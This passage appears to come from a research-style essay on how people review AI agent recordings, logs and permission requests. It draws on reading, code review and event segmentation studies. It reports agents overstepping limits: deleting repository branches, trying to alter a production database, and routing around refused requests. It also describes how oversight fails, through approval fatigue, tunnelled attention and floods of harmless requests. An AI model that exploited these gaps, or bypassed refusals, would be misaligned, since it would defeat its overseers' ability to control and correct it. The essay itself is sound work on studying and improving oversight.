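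The newest guideline, *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* (Safatle-Ribeiro, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), stays close to the European one. Thirty-five endoscopists voted on its capsule statements, each of which needed 80% agreement to pass. The statement on reading speed reached 68% in the first round and 96% after revision. It suggests reading in single view at an average of 10 images a second, and more slowly in the first part of the small bowel. Safatle-Ribeiro and colleagues describe the loss from faster reading or multiple views as small but measurable, and say most experts prefer to accept the longer reading time.

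A reader can meet the Brazilian average of 10 by going quickly through some stretches and slowly through others, whereas the European maximum of 10 applies throughout. Anyone writing a rule for agent recordings would face the same choice. An average speed controls how long a review takes, but only a maximum guarantees that a four-second dialog box stays visible for a minimum time.

The capsule figures shouldn't be turned directly into a speed for agent recordings, because an agent's mistakes can take longer to spot than a lesion. A lesion is a patch of unusual colour or shape that a trained reader can recognize at a glance. A wrong date in a calendar looks the same as a right one, so the reviewer has to read it and compare it with the request.

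### Skipping, blending and trails

Video players can speed up a recording in several ways, and the choice affects what remains visible. *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Höferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2012) compared four methods in a laboratory study with 24 participants. Frame-skipping shows only every nth frame, so the picture stays sharp but moving objects jump. Temporal blending merges successive frames into one, which keeps a trace of everything but makes moving objects blurred and ghostly. The researchers developed the other two methods themselves. One shows a sharp frame with a trail behind each moving object, and the other adds an arrow showing where the object is about to go.

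Participants had to identify objects and judge how they moved. Trails worked best for identifying objects, and arrows for judging motion. Plain frame-skipping did reasonably well at both tasks, though the researchers had expected it to do well at only one. The study compared methods of fast-forwarding, so it helps a designer choose a method rather than a speed.

People and cars in surveillance footage move continuously, while an agent's screen mostly sits still and then changes all at once, so an arrow predicting where a dialog box will go next is useless. A trail of fading outlines around the places the agent clicked could be more helpful, because each outline could stay visible after the click and show the reviewer where to look after pausing. Blending frames would leave a faint image of a brief message, but its text might be unreadable.

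### Following an argument at speed

Students often play recorded lectures faster than normal. *Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance* (Tharumalingam et al., 2025) combined 24 studies that compared test results after normal and faster playback. Scores fell only slightly at speeds up to 1.5x, but the loss grew with speed and became substantial at 2x and above. On a test with an average score of 75% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the estimates correspond to a loss of about 2 points at 1.5x and 17 points at 2.5x. Playing a one-hour lecture at 1.5x saves 20 minutes, and speeding up further to 2.5x saves another 16 minutes but lowers the score by about 15 more points.

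The lecture results don't show that agent recordings are safe to review at up to 1.5x. A lecturer talks nearly all the time, so speeding up a lecture compresses material that students have to take in. An agent recording may contain long waits that a reviewer can watch at 50x without losing anything, followed by a form that the agent filled in faster than a reviewer can check it, even at normal speed. Students are also tested on what the lecturer said, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether the agent acted correctly by comparing the screen with the request. The results do show that people can follow moderately accelerated material quite well, and that the losses don't grow in proportion to the time saved.

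Most traces are largely text, so the closest evidence comes from research on reading. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research to assess the claims of speed-reading courses and apps. It concludes that readers trade speed against accuracy. People are unlikely to double or triple their reading speed, from around 250 words a minute to 500–750, and still understand a text as well.

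One experiment that Rayner and colleagues discuss compared trained speed readers (about 700 words a minute), skimmers (about 600) and normal readers (about 250). The normal readers understood the most. The trained readers did somewhat better than the skimmers on general questions about easy passages, but not on details or on difficult passages. Skimming is thus a reasonable way to find out what a text is about, and Rayner and colleagues accept it for that purpose.

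The museum run shows why this is a problem for reviewers. A reviewer who skims its log will correctly gather that the agent found the official website, looked up ticket prices and added them. But the agent got details wrong. It used Friday instead of Saturday, and a 16 that appears on none of the museum's pages. The reviewer could summarize the run accurately and still approve the wrong answer.

Some speed-reading apps flash words one at a time in the same place so that the reader's eyes don't have to move. Rayner and colleagues object that this prevents people from going back to a word or phrase they have misunderstood. Comprehension suffered in an experiment that masked each word after its first reading. A log that scrolls past at a fixed speed creates a similar problem. The reviewer reaches the total of $64 and wants to check the $24 ticket price, but that line has scrolled away. A pause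 button and a way to scroll back may therefore matter as much as playback speed.

### Lines of code per hour

Code review involves both detection and comprehension, because a reviewer has to understand what the code does before spotting a defect. It is also the closest of these fields to reviewing coding agents, whose runs usually end in a set of changed files.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data from developers trained in a method that requires them to record their time and defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of the defects in designs. Faster reviews were less effective, even after the researchers adjusted for developers' ability. These developers were reviewing their own work, so they already knew what the code was meant to do, whereas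 someone reviewing an agent's code has to work that out first.

Jason Cohen's 2006 study of code review at Cisco, published by the toolmaker SmartBear, covered about 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average. But nobody assigned the reviewers a speed. Slowing down may help reviewers find defects, but finding defects also slows them down, because they stop to examine each one and write it up. Reviewers may also hurry through simple code that contains few defects. The Cisco figures therefore probably overstate how much a hasty reviewer would gain by slowing down, and Kemerer and Paulk's statistical adjustments only partly remove the same problem.

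Even as a rough guide, 200 lines an hour is a demanding standard. A coding agent can produce a 2,000-line change in minutes, but reviewing it at that rate would take ten hours. A team that allows one hour has chosen to review at ten times that rate, which is fast playback even if nobody thinks of it that way.

### Slowing down where something changes

Playback at a fixed speed gives an idle minute as much viewing time as a busy one. Adaptive playback slows down where much is changing and speeds up where little is. Clinicians already do this by hand when they review recordings from a capsule camera in the large bowel. *Clinicians' Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Lei, Nia and colleagues, 2023) gives a normal rate of 8 to 15 images a second. The reader speeds up where the capsule lingers and uses the mouse wheel to slow down where it moves quickly, often in the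 transverse colon. The paper notes that the best rate for a thorough examination remains an open question.

The exposure formula explains why this works for capsules. When the capsule barely moves, it photographs the same patch of tissue many times. A lesion there appears in more frames, so the reader can raise r in proportion to k and keep k/r unchanged. Software can save time on the same principle by removing nearly identical images. Rondonotti and colleagues report that this cuts reading time by up to half with very few missed diagnoses, unlike software that selects only the images it rates as suspicious.

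For surveillance video, Benjamin Höferlin and colleagues (2011) proposed an automatic version in *Information-based adaptive fast-forward for visual surveillance*. Their software estimates how much new information each frame adds to the one before, discounting random camera flicker, and sets the speed accordingly. An empty car park passes quickly, and playback slows when somebody walks into it. The later fast-forward study also asked participants to rate three ways of displaying the current speed. Without such a display, viewers can't tell whether a person is running or the player has sped up.

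Both methods rely on important events changing the picture, and in agent runs they often don't. In the museum run, loading a new page replaces nearly the whole screen, and so does scrolling through the opening hours. The click on Friday highlights one square in a calendar and changes a few digits of the ticket price beside it. A 60 by 60 pixel square would cover less than 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 screen. A player that sets its speed by visual change would slow down for the harmless scrolling and speed past the click, which is the first consequential error. A command that deletes a folder may add only one line to a terminal window, and an agent that uploads a private file in the background may change nothing on the screen.

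A better signal is the action log, which records a deletion whether or not it is visible. Suppose that a 90-minute recording contains 120 actions. The player could show five seconds around each action at normal speed, which takes ten minutes, and the remaining 80 minutes at 32x, which takes two and a half. The review would last twelve and a half minutes, slightly longer than at a constant 8x, but each action would get five seconds on the screen instead of about 0.6. The player could allow still more time for actions that delete, send or pay for something. A study would have to test whether reviewers catch more faults this way.

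Playback that sets its speed from the log can miss faults in which the agent does nothing. If a warning opens while the agent is waiting for a page and closes by itself after four seconds, the log may contain no action near it, and at 32x the warning is visible for only an eighth of a second. The player could also slow down whenever new text appears, but on a web page with advertisements and rotating banners, that might be most of the time.

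## Watching live and approving step by step

A reviewer watching a recording can pause it and go back if it plays too fast. In live monitoring, the agent sets the pace, and the reviewer can gain time only by interrupting the agent. With step approval, the agent waits for an answer, so the reviewer can take as long as needed on each request, but a fast agent soon sends another.

### Falling behind

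Suppose an agent takes a step every 5 seconds, and each step adds 100 words to the trace. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs 25 seconds for each step, so they fall 20 seconds further behind each time. After 59 steps, the median length of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, they are almost 20 minutes behind (59 × 20 = 1,180 seconds).

In general, if each step takes t seconds and adds w words, and the reader reads v words a second, the delay after n steps is n(w/v − t) seconds, if w/v is larger than t. The agent in the example finishes after 4 minutes and 55 seconds, when the reader is still on step 12. If the agent deletes a folder in step 30, the reader finishes reading about it ten minutes after it happened.

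Many agents are slower than this. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang put the time per step at 20 to 30 seconds for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, and a reader who needs 25 seconds per step can roughly keep up. But four such agents working in parallel together produce a step every 5 to 7.5 seconds. At one step every 5 seconds, the reader can take in only 20 words of each, so anyone monitoring a fast agent live has to skim.

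### The time left to intervene

The chance to intervene begins when a reviewer can first see that something is going wrong, and ends when nobody can undo the effect. In the museum run, the click on Friday is visible for about eight seconds, but the chance lasts much longer because nothing is final until the agent sends its answer. A reviewer who notices the wrong day in step 10 can still tell the agent to go back. If the task had been to buy the tickets, the chance would have ended with the click on the payment button. If an agent announces a payment and makes it a second later, a live viewer has only that second to react.

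Step approval removes this time limit, but each request usually covers a single action and shows little context. The museum agent might ask for permission to select 12 June, and a reviewer who doesn't check which day of the week that is will approve it. Approving a plan in advance has the opposite weakness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action. The museum agent's plan to select Saturday and add up the prices would have looked fine to a reviewer.

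When the reviewer isn't paying attention, a live run continues, whereas an agent that needs approval waits until the person returns. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with 12 regular AI users, conducted before a larger experiment. One person described starting an agent, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

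Being active doesn't guarantee attention either. One interviewee described long exchanges made up mainly of answers such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". In the experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. An approval prompt gives people like these more time, but they also need to know what to look for.

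### Four strategies on live websites

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ways to supervise an agent during a run. The study compared four oversight strategies, with 48 participants supervising agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and agent divide the work (delegation structure) and how closely the person is involved (engagement level).

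The choice of strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening once such an action became visible did not improve as much.

Agreeing on a plan can reduce the number of uncorrected problems without making supervisors any better at noticing them. Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 runs and its supervisors correct a quarter of these, leaving 30 uncorrected. If agreeing on a plan halves the number of problematic runs to 20, and supervisors still correct a quarter, 15 remain uncorrected. Someone who looked only at the final results might credit the supervisors with more vigilance and give them more agents to watch.

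The result on correction is harder to interpret than the one on exposure. Researchers can measure correction only in runs where something goes wrong, so a strategy that prevents problems also leaves fewer cases to study. Those cases may also be harder to correct if planning removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones. Participants might then have become somewhat better at intervening without their success rate rising.

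No strategy was best on all the subjective measures, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in trust. Chen and colleagues conclude from the participants' comments that, to intervene, people needed the right controls and also had to recognize, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment required their judgement. A stop button would not have helped anyone who saw the museum agent's calendar and had no reason to check the day.

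### An agent on manipulative websites

Websites can be designed to make risky moments hard to recognize. Designers use the term *dark patterns* for interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how 22 people dealt with 16 such patterns while doing the tasks themselves and while supervising OpenAI's browser agent Operator.

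The supervisors watched recordings of the agent rather than live runs. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip ahead to signal disagreement. These are some of the results:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
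| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Claims that other people chose a product | 100% | 91% |

Across all 16 patterns, avoidance rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Judging by the percentages, each result covers only about ten or twelve people, so the fall from 100% to 91% probably reflects a single person's result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of supervision, because people working alone had to avoid the patterns themselves, while supervisors may sometimes have watched an agent that had already avoided one.

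Supervisors did better even though they didn't recognize more of the manipulation. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so escaped a trap they had not identified. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of responses when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues describe this as attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't clicked, "I did not even see other ones".

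The display added to the difficulty by showing the agent's written plan beside its actions on the screen. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions when the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants could pause the recording, but a live viewer who looks away to read the plan may never see what the agent did in the meantime.

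Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This supports step approval, at least when requests are rare and obviously important.

### What developers do

Developers who use coding agents every day seldom watch them closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored the agent, and when they did, they usually glanced at the log or the reasoning.

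Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers saw little need to read along because they divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Some relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Noticing a problem didn't always let them rescue the run. One developer found that the agent would not get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In such cases live monitoring saves only the time that the rest of the failed run would have taken.

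The 17 developers were experienced users, and 12 of them worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents can also handle much longer tasks now than in the summer of 2025, so quick glances may cover a smaller part of each run.

More recently, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they review its changes step by step. 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

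Respondents could choose several answers, and at least ten must have said both that they monitor little and that they interrupt when necessary. These people may do one on a private prototype and the other at work, or intervene only when they happen to notice something. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well check less than they reported.

In the same survey, about half of respondents (47.7%) believed they read individual permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

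Usage data also show people moving away from approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, this rises to more than 40% among the most experienced users, while the share of turns that people interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to monitor the agent loosely as it works instead of approving each step.

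### Approval fatigue in numbers

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of care that comes from approving one request after another. Claude Code's original default settings made this likely. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic has published approval rates from real use in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The later article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While the testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about, and approving the prompt did no damage.

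A smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The rates vary widely:

| Who decided | What the agent asked for | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users, earlier article | All permission prompts | 93% |
| Claude Code users, later article | All permission prompts | 97% |
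| Claude Code users, later article | Approval of a plan | 61% |
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| People supervising a simulated day, asked about each action | Actions that went too far | 40% |

A 97% approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. People reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. That difference could be a sign of carelessness, but developers may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

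The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer is known. Testers blocked it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

In the simulated day, people who approved or rejected each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. Their sessions were short, supervising was their only job, and they saw several suspicious requests instead of one. The testers had code to write and had already seen a long series of harmless prompts, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent.

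Another group in the same experiment wrote rules for which actions the agent could take alone and which it had to ask about. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their own rules sent back to them, so people don't necessarily read a request carefully just because they asked to see it. This doesn't prove that writing rules made people more lenient, because the rules had already sorted the actions.

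Anthropic used its experiment to argue for *auto mode*, in which a second AI model checks risky actions instead of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no project to lose. Still, a user would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the automatic check. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

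### When asking more often makes things worse

If approving requests tires people, an extra request can make them less likely to answer later ones correctly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for an agent whose actions pass through a guard, a program that either allows an action or refers it to a person.

The guard gives each action a risk score, written s(a) for an action a, between 0 and 100. It allows the action if s(a) is below a threshold θ and refers it otherwise, so lowering θ means asking more often. The person's reliability r, the probability of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number ℓ of requests reviewed so far:

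r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their reliability begins to fall. With C = 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions through the 25th request and 70% at the 40th. The rate reaches its minimum of 20% by the 65th.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never refers it or because a tired reviewer approves it. If there are D dangerous actions and the guard allows G of them by itself, the expected share that gets through is

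(G + Σ(1 − r(ℓ))) / D,

where the sum covers the dangerous actions that the guard refers. Lowering θ reduces G but raises ℓ, which makes the second term larger.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult to classify:

| Capacity C | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
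| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy depends heavily on whether the reviewer is assumed to tire. Turan also calculated the policy with the lowest penalty when fatigue is ignored, counting 1 point for an unnecessary question, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval and 50 for allowing one that should never run. Under those assumptions, the guard should refer almost everything to the reviewer.

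Once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra question lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points, until reliability reaches its minimum. If ten dangerous actions are still to come before that point, one extra question reduces the expected number of catches by 0.2. When the reviewer is still 70% reliable, the question makes up for that loss only if the action it covers has at least a 29% chance of being dangerous. Reading an ordinary file is far less likely than that to be dangerous. The decline in reliability also allows abuse, because a flood of harmless requests can wear a reviewer down before a harmful one arrives.

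The model shows that more approval can lower safety under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't show that this happens with real reviewers. Turan acknowledges choosing the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, and the formula doesn't account for recovery after a break. In the test set, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, so the best rates of 64% to 72% don't carry over to ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless and the best rate is probably much lower. The labels are also debatable, since three simulated reviewers, played by language models, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

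The least realistic assumption may be that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If real users are similar, fewer approval requests will preserve what attention they have, but to review well they would also need requests that make the danger easier to see.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Despite these weaknesses, step approval is the only form of review that holds an action back until a person answers. After-the-fact review comes too late for a payment or a deletion without a backup, and live monitoring works only if somebody is watching and reacts in time. Anthropic lists incidents from its own use of agents in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to alter a production database.

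Even an inattentive reviewer can be worth asking if the possible loss is large. Suppose that one in 200 deletions is wrong and destroys 20 hours of work, and that the reviewer catches 14% of the wrong ones. Each request then saves about 50 seconds of work on average, more than the five seconds the interruption takes. If a backup limits the loss to ten minutes, each request saves less than half a second, and it would be better not to ask.

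This calculation is a reason to sort actions by their consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how to supervise payments, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders, while ordinary navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards. Fewer actions need approval if more of them are reversible, and the paper also recommends making them so where possible, for example by drafting an email instead of sending it or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it.

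Many developers already sort requests in this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its automatic check did far better than the testers.

Approval can also require more than a click. A poster for the 2026 security conference DEF CON, published by AI Village, proposes that the person type a prediction of what the agent will do before approving it. The researchers then compare the prediction with what the agent does. Someone who hasn't read the request will find it hard to write a prediction. Typing takes far longer than clicking, so requiring a prediction would be unbearable for every file change but reasonable before deleting a database.

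A refusal may stop less than the reviewer intended. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. A reviewer who refuses a command to delete a folder hasn't specified whether the agent may delete the files in it one by one, so the approval prompt should let the reviewer reject the whole approach as well as the single action.

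## Where to cut a long run and how large to make the pieces

An approval prompt usually covers one action, so step approval cuts a run into very small chunks. Single details, such as the day in a calendar, are then easy to check, but some errors show only when a reviewer compares two steps. In step 8 of the museum run, the agent looks for a youth price and finds none. In step 11, it includes a youth price of $16 in a total. A reviewer who judges these steps separately may accept both, because an unsuccessful search is harmless and $16 is a plausible price.

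### How viewers divide a film into events

People divide what they watch into events without being asked. To find these divisions, psychologists have viewers of a film press a button whenever one meaningful activity ends and another begins. In a film of someone washing dishes, a viewer will probably press the button after each clean dish goes on the towel, according to *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*. Viewers largely agree on these boundaries, and *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* reports that they place them consistently even a year later.

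Events have no fixed size. *Organisation of event files* explains that making tea can be one event or several, such as opening a cupboard, taking out a cup and filling the kettle, depending on what interests the viewer. In *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017) used button presses from 208 viewers who had marked large events to find the boundaries between them. These were about 17 seconds apart in a film of somebody making breakfast and about 27 seconds apart in one of somebody setting up for a party.

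Event segmentation theory, which Zacks developed with other researchers, uses prediction to explain why people perceive boundaries between events. A viewer uses a mental model of the current event to predict what comes next. When the predictions suddenly get worse, the viewer updates the model and perceives a boundary. If the theory holds for agent runs, a wrong click stands out only when it surprises the reviewer. For example, if the agent clicked Friday instead of Saturday, a reviewer who expected Saturday would notice, but one who only expected it to pick a day would not perceive a boundary.

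Boundaries matter because people remember them better than the middles of events. *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* reports that viewers notice a missing piece of film sooner if it came from a boundary. It also describes an experiment in which people who saw only the boundaries recalled a film as well as people who saw all of it, while people who saw only the middles of events recalled less. This is a problem for a reviewer of the museum run, because the click on Friday probably falls in the middle of an event, choosing the tickets.

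### Pausing at a boundary

Gold and colleagues tested whether marking boundaries improves memory. They edited films of everyday tasks so that the picture slowed down, froze for a second while a bell rang, and then continued. In one version this happened at event boundaries, in another halfway between them, and a third version was unedited. Viewers then described everything they remembered. These are the shares of actions at event boundaries that they recalled:

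| Version of the film | First experiment (98 people) | Second experiment (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27% | 28% |
| Pauses in the middle of events | 31% | 30% |
| Pauses at boundaries | 37% | 36% |

Pausing at boundaries helped most, but mainly with recall of the boundaries themselves. Recall of all actions together rose only from 25 or 26% to 29%. The table may also overstate the effect of the pauses, because viewers of the edited films afterwards saw still pictures of the moments where the film had paused. In the second experiment, viewers of the unedited film got a fast replay instead, which gave them a second look but didn't single out the boundaries.

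In an older experiment that Gold and colleagues describe, commercials at event boundaries improved memory for a television detective story, while commercials in the middle of events impaired it. The brief pauses in the middle of events did not impair memory, possibly because a still picture gives viewers time to take in what they have just seen, whereas a commercial gives them something else to think about. Stopping halfway through a subtask to answer a message is more like watching a commercial.

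All these experiments tested memory for familiar activities, and remembering a step is different from judging it. They support pausing at natural boundaries, but they don't show that doing so would help reviewers find more faults.

### What a reviewer can hold in mind

Comparing two steps also requires working memory, which briefly holds information while people process it. It holds a limited number of items, but people can combine several items into one, which psychologists call chunking. Someone reviewing the museum run might combine "Friday", "two adults" and "residents' box empty" into "standard tickets". That leaves room for the children's prices, but the reviewer is no longer thinking about the day.

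*Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested how much working memory matters in code review. Fifty software developers, 46 of them professionals, searched for defects in one small and two larger code changes. Some of the defects were *delocalized*, meaning that a reviewer has to combine several parts of the code to find them. In one, a function expected a table column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that called it passed them in the opposite order, and a reviewer could see the error only by reading both parts.

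Developers with a larger working memory tended to find more of the delocalized defects, a moderate association that almost disappeared for other defects. The guessed youth price resembles a delocalized defect because the reviewer has to connect the sum with the earlier search. The wrong day is more local, since a reviewer who remembers the request can recognize it from a single screenshot.

A cut may put an extra burden on this store. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the idea that people form separate mental representations of what comes before and after an event boundary. If a display cuts the run between steps 8 and 11, the reviewer has to carry "no youth price found" from one piece to the next.

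### Four ways to cut the museum run

The simplest method is to cut after a fixed time or number of steps. If every step of the museum run took 20 seconds, one-minute pieces would contain three steps each. A designer can also cut whenever the agent changes to another page or tool, or follow the subtasks in the agent's plan. The fourth method is to cut by decision, so that each piece contains the agent's choice together with the steps that led to it. The table shows what happens to the two errors:

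| Where to cut | Pieces (steps) | The click on Friday | The guessed youth price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three steps | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 | Shares a piece with the opening hours, apart from the choice of tickets | First search and guess in different pieces |
| By web page | 1, 2–3, 4, 5–8, 9, 10–12 | Shares a piece with the choice of tickets | First search in an earlier piece, but second look at the ticket page beside the guess |
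| By planned subtask | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | Shares a piece with the choice of tickets | Search and guess in different pieces |
| By decision | 1–4, 5–6, 7, 8–11, 12 | In a short piece about the day | Search and guess in the same piece |

Cutting a run at fixed intervals is easy to automate, but chance determines which steps end up together. If two related steps are d steps apart, each piece contains m steps, and the first cut falls at random, the chance that a cut separates them is d/m, or 100% if d is larger than m. Steps 8 and 11 are three steps apart, so pieces of three steps always separate them, pieces of four separate them 75% of the time, and pieces of six 50% of the time.

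Overlapping pieces remove this risk for steps that are close together. If each piece repeats the last three steps of the one before, any two steps up to three apart appear together in some piece. But with pieces of six steps, the reviewer sees nearly every step twice. It may take less work to start each piece with a list of unresolved points, in this case "youth price not found", although a person or program has to notice them first.

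Cutting by page works well for the museum run because the agent happened to return to the ticket page before it guessed. The reviewer sees a page without a youth price and then a sum that includes one. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cuts web agent runs the same way to draw a timeline, in which each coloured block is a web address and each dot in it is an action. In one example, the repeating colours make it obvious that a failed run went back and forth between a login page and a search page. The museum run would look fine on such a timeline, because the agent visited sensible pages and made its mistakes on them. For a coding agent that does everything in one terminal, the whole run might be a single block.

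Cutting a run at its planned subtasks gives each piece a purpose that the reviewer can check it against. Under the heading "Select tickets for Saturday", a calendar set to Friday is obviously wrong. But if the piece after "Find the youth price" begins with a number, the heading can mislead the reviewer into thinking the agent found a youth price.

Only cutting by decision puts the wrong day in its own piece and keeps everything about the youth price in one piece. It is also the hardest cut to produce, because a program has to recognize the decisions. The agent's written reasoning will show the guess if the agent explained where the 16 came from, but it may not mention choosing Friday if that click was a slip. A program could instead use the action log and treat every value the agent enters or selects as a decision, but on a long form that would cut the run into dozens of pieces again.

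### Small changes and split changes

Evidence from code review seems to favour small pieces. Baum and colleagues had participants review a small code change, which showed them 31 lines of code, and two larger ones, which showed 233 and 490 lines. They planted the same type of defect, two swapped values, in the small change and one of the larger ones. Reviewers were more likely to find it in the small change, but all participants reviewed that change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

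But the small change was less work in total, and cutting up a long run doesn't make it shorter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) made a fairer comparison for this purpose. In that study, 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. The changes gave one of the enemies a new way of moving and, separately, reorganized code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received the changes as one package, and the other half received them as two, divided by purpose. The code contained three planted defects.

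| | One package (14 people) | Two packages (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it is based on seven comments. In one of them, a reviewer of the single package objected that only one class used a certain method, when others used it too. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues wanted to replicate, had found that people did better on review tasks with split changes and needed about the same time. The two studies suggest that dividing work by purpose does little harm and may prevent misunderstandings, but they don't settle whether it helps people find more defects.

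The order of the pieces could also matter. Baum and colleagues proposed that a review tool should keep related parts as close together as possible, ideally on the same screen, and show information before the reviewer needs it. Their experiment compared orders that were good by these principles with orders that were bad, but they could not reliably conclude that order affected how efficiently people reviewed. They had fewer participants than planned, so they could have missed a real effect. The principles are still a reasonable guide for agent runs. For example, a display could repeat the result of step 8 beside the sum in step 11.

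### How long a look is enough

Reviewers also need time at the start of each piece to work out what is going on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on human judgements by having people compare pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and choose the better one. With very short clips, people spent much of their time understanding the situation, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

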